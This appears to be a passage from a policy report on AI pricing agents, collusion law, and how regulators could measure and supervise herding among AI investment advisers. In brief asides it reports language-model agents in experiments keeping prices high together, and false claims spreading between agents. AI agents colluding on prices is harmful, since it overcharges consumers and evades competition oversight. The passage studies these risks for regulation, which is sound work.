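The Lithuanian case raises an odder problem for AI agents, because an agent may be the only one that reads the company's notices. EU law would then have to settle whether a school "knew" what its agent had read. If it did, knowledge would be much easier to prove, since the agent's logs show which messages it opened. If it did not, schools could avoid liability by letting an agent handle their mail.

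Landlords in New York would be in a different position from driving schools, but perhaps not a worse one. Each agent in the example collects private data from only one client, so a landlord could argue that the program as a whole never collects from two or more owners. A tenant could reply that the agents also gather other landlords' advertised rents. The landlord's argument would be much weaker if the company trained its next model on all its clients' leases.

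### Should "agreement" cover it?

Sethi thinks the law can already reach cases like the driving schools if courts go back to their reasons for tolerating tacit collusion. A pricing algorithm can be examined and tested, which makes proof easier. A court can also tell a firm to stop using a collusive feature without setting its prices or hiding other firms' prices. Sethi concludes that designing or adopting an algorithm with such a feature should count as a tacit agreement, even if nobody intended to collude and the program used only public prices.

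Sethi takes three scenarios from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke and proposes a test for each. If firms write fixed rules into their own programs, experts would check the code for rules that reward a rival's high prices and punish its low ones. If programs learn for themselves, experts would run them in a simulated market and see whether they arrive at the same strategy. If rivals use a common supplier, the court would check whether the users' average price rises as more of them sign up.

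This last test is close to one that Harrington (2025) develops in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*. Extending the two-landlord example to five landlords shows why it might work. Each landlord lets 10 − p apartments, plus 0.125 for every dollar of rent that each of the other four charges. The competitive price is still 6.67 and the joint-profit price is still 10. The program maximises the combined profit of the landlords who use it, and each of the others maximises their own profit.

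| Landlords using the program | Users' rent | Other landlords' rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| 3 | 7.82 | 6.90 |
| 4 | 8.72 | 7.18 |
| 5 | 10.00 | |

When only one landlord uses the program, there are no other users' profits to take into account, so its rent is competitive. The program counts the profit of each new user too, which raises the rent. If it worked for each client separately, every rent in the table would be 6.67. Harrington therefore predicts that if firms have an agreement, average prices rise with the rate of adoption and users charge more than non-users. Without an agreement, average prices should stay the same as adoption rises. Plaintiffs could run this test before suing when prices and adoption dates are public. Harrington also suggests an audit in which experts run the program at different adoption rates, but that requires access to the code.

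The test is better at detecting joint pricing than at detecting an agreement. Harrington lists a third party that raises prices on its own, without its clients' knowledge, as a separate kind of harm, and such a company could design a program that produces this table. The German petrol stations show the same difficulty. Their margins rose with adoption, but the programs may have learned to keep prices high by themselves. The driving schools might fail the test too, although they made no agreement. This matters a lot for Harrington, who is looking for evidence of an agreement as the law now defines it, but hardly matters for Sethi, who treats adopting the program as the agreement.

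Sethi's simulation test may also miss some of what language models do, because it checks for a pattern of reward and punishment. The Gemini and Claude agents in Lee's experiment seldom punished rivals for undercutting them, so a similar model might pass the test while its customers' prices stayed high. The test's results would also depend on the wording of the instructions, as Garra's did, and a company might replace the model before a court finished testing it.

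Opponents of a wider rule start by arguing that there is no rim, meaning no agreement among the competitors themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics, in a brief supporting the Atlantic City hotels, argued that thousands of hotels in many places subscribe to the same software, and that subscribing does not imply an agreement about anything. Automating a lawful activity doesn't make it unlawful either. The Ninth Circuit worried that businesses would have to avoid any good service their competitors already used, and might end up with a worse one.

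Banning useful tools carries a real risk. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with rent software cut rents faster in downturns. A school that had bought its agent in good faith could also face a claim for three times the overcharge. But a useful tool can still do harm. Harrington argues that the better a program follows demand, the higher the markup it can build in before clients leave, because a client that quits to undercut its rivals also loses the program's good advice.

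Sethi replies to the critics that courts would forbid only the collusive feature, and firms could keep the rest. That seems right for a program whose code gives weight to a rival's profit. A court could order the company to set that weight to zero, and clients would keep their demand forecasts. A language model has no explicit setting of this kind to change. The obvious substitute is to instruct the model not to collude, but such instructions had contradictory effects in the laboratory.

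## How a matchmaker could be supervised

The ten driving schools and their supplier would probably not be liable under competition law, because it targets agreements and they made none. A supervisor doesn't need to find an agreement before it asks a company for data, tests its systems or attaches conditions to its business, and it can do all this before anyone breaks the law. A financial regulator supervising one provider whose program advises 200,000 people on their investments would want to know how similarly the clients act, how much they could move a market on a bad day, and which conditions would do more good than harm.

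### Measuring how alike the clients are

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny published the usual measure of herding in 1992, in a study of US pension fund managers. For one stock in one period, it is

H = |p − E| − A

Here p is the proportion of trading clients who bought, E is the proportion who usually buy, and A is the average gap between p and E that chance alone would produce. If 80 of 100 trading clients buy a stock and 55 per cent usually buy, the gap is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Even if the clients acted independently, p would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 0.05. A is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04, so H is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The pension managers in the 1992 study averaged only about 0.03.

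The original study calculated E from all the stocks traded in the same quarter. This works for managers who pick some stocks over others, but it fails if an adviser tells everyone to sell everything. If only 10 per cent of clients are buyers in each stock, p and E are both 0.10, and the measure shows no herding even though nearly everyone is selling. A regulator should therefore compare each day's trades with the same clients' habits over, say, the past year. A quarter is also far too long a period for AI agents, which in Wang and Saxena's simulation sold within four minutes of a headline. And the measure ignores the size of trades, so 80 purchases of $100 score the same as 80 purchases of $100,000.

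Because H does not show why clients acted alike, the regulator could also calculate it for similar investors who use other advisers. If their H is 0.15 on the same day, news and habit probably explain most of the 0.21 measured for the provider's clients, and the shared adviser perhaps explains the remaining 0.06.

Measures of trading miss clients who hold identical portfolios and never trade, so the regulator also needs to measure how far holdings overlap. For two clients, it can take the smaller of their two percentages in each asset and add these up. If one has 60 per cent in an index fund and 40 per cent in bonds, and the other has 50 per cent in the fund, 30 per cent in the bonds and 20 per cent in one company, the overlap is 50 + 30 = 80 per cent. An average overlap of 80 per cent is mostly harmless if it is in broad index funds, but worrying if it is in a few small companies, because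 the clients could not all sell at once without a large fall in price.

The regulator should measure a provider's market share by the money that moves on its advice, since Felices y Forrados managed no money, yet its emails moved billions. It should also check which providers use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suggest tracking a Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared shares) over the models, prompts and tools that AI agents have in common. Three providers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, the same as about 2.6 equal providers. If the two largest run on the same model, the index is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the same as about 1.5 equal providers.

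### A stress test with one provider

Suppose the 200,000 clients each move $5,000 into a group of companies whose tradable shares are worth $100 billion. Together they spend $1 billion and buy 1 per cent of the shares. At the Chilean elasticity of −0.45, the price rises by 1/0.45, or about 2.2 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of −0.3, the estimate from US target-date funds, gives 3.3 per cent, while −10, near the high end of the older US studies, gives 0.1 per cent. That range is too wide to justify a precise limit on the provider's size. The regulator could narrow it by checking how prices moved after the provider's past recommendations.

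It can also run the test backwards, choosing a level of damage and looking for scenarios that would cause it. Banking supervisors call this a reverse stress test. A price move of 10 per cent would take purchases of 4.5 per cent of the shares, or $4.5 billion, which could come from 900,000 clients moving $5,000 each or the existing 200,000 moving $22,500 each. Nagaraj and Lee think this method suits AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. The figures are rough, since an elasticity estimated from moves of 1 per cent may not hold for moves of 10 per cent.

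A test of one provider leaves out the effect of the others' trades. If four advisers of this size use the same model and react to the same headline, each test would show a price move of 2.2 per cent, but together they could move the price by almost 9 per cent. The calculation also covers only the first round of trades. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, falling prices triggered automatic sales that made the crash far worse.

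### What financial regulators have done so far

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests. The committee wanted firms to prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). Its report noted that neither regulator ran such tests and that witnesses had warned of AI trading amplifying herd behaviour (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that an AI market stress test would be valuable (Claims Journal, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026).

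The committee set no date for the tests, although some accounts say it wanted them by the end of 2026. That deadline applied to FCA guidance on consumer protection and to the Treasury's naming of "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, answered in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests are useful and rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She offered scenario analysis and simulations of herding among AI agents, but no AI-specific market stress test. She wrote that, on the evidence so far, financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, although the risk could grow rapidly.

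The simulations became *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the researchers compare them with simple rule-based traders. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether this amplifies stress, and which interventions help. Logos is a research project, not a test that firms must pass.

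In *Agents of change*, a speech at the end of June, Breeden (2026) went further and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift in the Bank's approach after years of insisting that existing rules were enough. Both of Breeden's ideas would make agents act alike. A kill switch would also stop clients from selling when they need to for ordinary reasons, and an instruction to hold shares in a crisis would correlate agents' behaviour by design, though this might be useful.

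In October, the Bank of England was considering AI turmoil as a scenario for its next system-wide exercise, which tests banks, insurers and funds together, but it had not made a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI is deepening connections across finance through shared technologies and providers. The Bank has decided to include advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, but that test covers cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An adviser could therefore pass it even if its program told all its clients to sell in the same minute, as long as its servers stayed up.

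Naming the critical third parties has gone faster. Oversight of the first four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) began on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). By mid-November the Treasury had added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Three regulators jointly oversee all nine. The regime exists to manage the risk that a supplier fails or suffers disruption, which does not cover a shared model that runs perfectly and gives thousands of clients the same advice.

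International work also focuses mainly on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, consulted in June on 12 sound practices for how each institution governs its own AI. In another report, the board singled out areas where market behaviour may become correlated as a priority for monitoring, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Ren and colleagues point out that US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI.

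### Why monitoring may not be enough

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve system, argue that monitoring cannot remove the worst part of the risk. In their model, each agent's harm comes from its own mistakes, which are independent of other agents' mistakes, and from a common shock, such as a fault in an AI model that they all use. The shock occurs with probability p and adds M to the average agent's harm. As the number of agents grows, the harm from their own mistakes averages out to a constant m, so the harm per agent is m in normal times and M + m when the shock occurs.

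In their example, M = 1, p = 3 per cent and m = 0.15, so the average harm is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18. They measure bad outcomes by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, here the worst 5 per cent. The shock is present in three fifths of those, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents never brings it below 0.75, though it would fall towards 0.15 without the common shock.

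So far this shows only that a shared fault, like the correlation r in the variance formula, does not average out. The case against monitoring must also assume that the harmful action cannot be undone and that monitoring catches it only afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee give a second example in which every agent is exposed to the shock. Half of them take the harmful action when the shock strikes, and 1 per cent take it when there is no shock. With the same 3 and 5 per cent as before, the expected shortfall is 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.304. Stricter monitoring does not change this, but halving the proportion of exposed agents cuts it to 0.157, as does a safeguard that prevents half of the extra harmful actions. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators must limit shared dependence on any one model before anything goes wrong.

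Nagaraj and Lee stress that all these numbers are illustrative, and they did not fit any of them to a real market. The conclusion that monitoring is useless also follows almost directly from the assumption that it comes too late. How much it applies to matchmakers therefore depends on whether a supervisor can step in before most clients have acted. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an early ten-minute block on the agents' new orders prevented most of the price drop. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring works well against reversible harm. Most of the Chilean price moves disappeared within three weeks, but the savers who had bought high and sold low did not get their money back.

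Nagaraj and Lee find that limiting shared dependence also leaves a gap when agents respond to one another. If each agent takes on 60 per cent of the others' average harm, the expected shortfall rises from 0.75 to 1.875, through the same multiplier as in Cooper and John's model, here 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If agents also defer to each other more in a crisis than on a quiet day, they will move together even if no two share a model, so using many suppliers would not prevent it.

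### Who would have to comply

What a regulator can do depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may bring their agents to a shared environment with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A robo-adviser that runs all its clients' accounts is close to the first setting, since one update can change how it manages every account. A marketplace can set rules for visiting agents but can't see inside them. Imposing conditions on a single provider does little to control agents that meet on the open internet.

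Even the provider may not know enough to comply. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation assumes firms understand and control the tools they use, but the companies that built and adapted an AI system hold much of the knowledge about it. They would extend regulation to those companies. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would put new duties on companies like Microsoft.

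### Separate data and the freedom to refuse

Barriers between rivals' data are a remedy for collusion, and the RealPage settlement relies on them. They make forecasts less accurate, especially for small clients whose own records are too sparse to learn from. A provider could comply on paper by storing each client's records separately and then training one model on all of them. It could also program every client's software to take rivals' profits into account, without using any private data.

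A regulator could look for leaks by running two copies of the program. In one copy, a landlord has twice as many empty apartments, and everything else, including public rents, is the same. If the two copies recommend different rents to that landlord's rival, private data is leaking through the barrier between them. This test would catch data that the program uses when it makes a recommendation. To find out what the program learned from the landlord's records in training, the regulator would have to retrain it without them, which would be much more expensive.

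Freedom to refuse also helps mainly against collusion, because one client who undercuts the others can bring prices down. It helps much less against herding. If a tenth of the clients in the stress test ignored the recommendation, the price would rise by 2.0 per cent instead of 2.2. Refusing can cost clients money, for instance if they leave their savings in cash, as some people did in the British robo-advice experiment.

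A provider could let clients refuse recommendations but discourage them from doing so, by making acceptance the default or demanding a written reason for every refusal. To detect this, the regulator could measure how long a refusal takes and how often clients change a recommendation. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, since people also accept good advice. Agents that trade every few minutes need a different arrangement because, as Breeden says, a human is unlikely to be able to approve every action. Clients could instead set limits beforehand, such as a minimum selling price or a maximum order size.

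### Spreading clients over time and over models

Staggering recommendations reduces price pressure. If the provider spreads the $1 billion of purchases evenly over 20 trading days, each day's purchases raise the price by 0.11 per cent. If each rise then fades steadily over 15 trading days, roughly as in Chile, the combined effect peaks at about 0.9 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent.

Staggering gives the last clients a worse price whenever the advice contains real news, since the price will have moved before their turn. Drawing a new random order each time would share this cost fairly. The provider would also have to keep the schedule secret, or other traders would buy first. Staggering works best when the program does the trading, because people who learn they are last will trade before their turn.

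A provider could technically comply with a rule to spread out its messages by sending them five minutes apart, so the regulator would have to tie the spacing to the market's trading volume. In a market like Chile's, where $205 million of shares trade a day, a cap of 10 per cent of daily trading would spread the $1 billion over about 49 days. Few recommendations would still be worth following by then, so a strict cap would come close to banning the advice.

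The provider could also vary the advice itself. This does clients no harm when they are competing for the same place, such as a slot at the mill, since each gains from being sent somewhere different. With investments, though, some clients would get a portfolio that the provider considers second best, which may conflict with its duty to each of them. The provider could also vary the advice only on paper, by writing the same recommendation in five styles. Even real differences may not be enough, as Wang and Saxena's test of five investor personalities showed.

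A supervisor could cap each provider's market share to reduce common exposure, and perhaps collusion. In Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries, those sharing a software provider seemed to protect one another's profits only when the provider controlled at least 30 per cent of the capacity near the market price. This threshold comes from one market, so it's a weak basis for a general cap. A cap also hurts clients, because the best provider has to turn some of them away, and a smaller one may charge more or give worse advice. A provider could get round the cap by splitting into two brands that run on the same model.

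Splitting clients between models only partly reduces the harm in the worst cases. In Nagaraj and Lee's first example, if half the agents use one model and half use another, and each model has its own 3 per cent chance of a shock, expected shortfall falls from 0.75 to about 0.66. Each shock does half the damage, but shocks are nearly twice as frequent. With four models, expected shortfall falls to about 0.43. Average harm stays at 0.18 throughout. These figures assume that the models fail independently, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

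### A register and a price on messages

Registration does not prevent harm by itself, but the other rules depend on it. The researchers who studied German petrol stations and Australian batteries had to infer or piece together who used which software. A register would cost most clients little, though it could drive out small advisers if it came with a large financial guarantee, as in Chile. A provider could comply on paper by registering its brand but not the company that supplies the model, or by never updating the entry. Outdated entries matter because a new version can change the advice overnight, as the Gemini update did in the mock online shop. A useful register would therefore list the model and its version, the number of clients, and the markets in which they trade.

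Charging agents for contact addresses the flood of messages they can otherwise send at almost no cost, as prices did in Strange Loop Canon's simulation. A fee could also slow the spread of false claims between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak becomes large when each affected agent affects more than one other on average. If an agent can message five others and persuades a quarter of them, that average is 1.25, and a false claim can reach about 37 per cent of the agents. A fee that cut the contacts to three would lower the average to 0.75, and the claim would usually die out.

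The fee on messages would fall hardest on newcomers and poorer clients, who need to approach many strangers. A provider could get around it by refunding it later, or by letting its own agents share information inside its system, where there are no messages to charge for. The fee would also do little to deter a cartel, since two cement makers, for example, need only a few messages to agree on a price.

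### Auditing without exposing the clients

If every firm kept audit records in the same format, an investigator could trace a false headline from provider to provider and find every account that traded on it. Ren and colleagues list ten things a firm should record for each decision by a trading agent, including the inputs and when they arrived, the model version, any human approval, and records from outsiders such as brokers. Researchers most often record the agent's own reasoning, which is the weakest evidence because it may not be what caused a trade. They least often check whether the agent makes the same decision when given the same inputs again. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

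A provider could therefore technically comply by filing thousands of pages of its agents' explanations. In an invented example from the survey, an agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, and the explanations alone would not reveal the gap. Even good records may not be enough. On one benchmark of failed runs with several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

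The larger drawback for clients is the loss of confidentiality. A file with every landlord's rents and vacancies would help an auditor find a cartel. If the landlords got hold of it, it would also help the cartel catch members who undercut the agreed rents, so an auditor that pools the records becomes a second hub through which landlords could coordinate.

The regulator needs only part of the file for some measures. The herding measure requires only the number of buyers and sellers, and the overlap measure requires holdings without names. Tests for joint pricing require much more, including each client's sales and costs. For these, the regulator could run its own code on the provider's computers and take away only the result. The provider might feed the code doctored records, so the regulator would still need to compare a sample of the records with brokers' statements or signed leases.

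Each day, the provider could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint discloses nothing about the clients, and the regulator would ask for the records themselves only when it opened an investigation. The fingerprints would stop a provider from changing its records after an incident, but not from recording false figures to begin with.

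Secrecy also prevents the public from checking the regulator's work. For example, the monitor's reports on RealPage are confidential, so tenants can't read them. The regulator could publish averages after a delay of perhaps a year, but averages hide each client's figures only where there are many clients. If a town has two petrol stations, each can use the average and its own figure to work out its rival's. The regulator would have to withhold figures for such towns, even though the German study found that pricing software can raise margins in markets that small.
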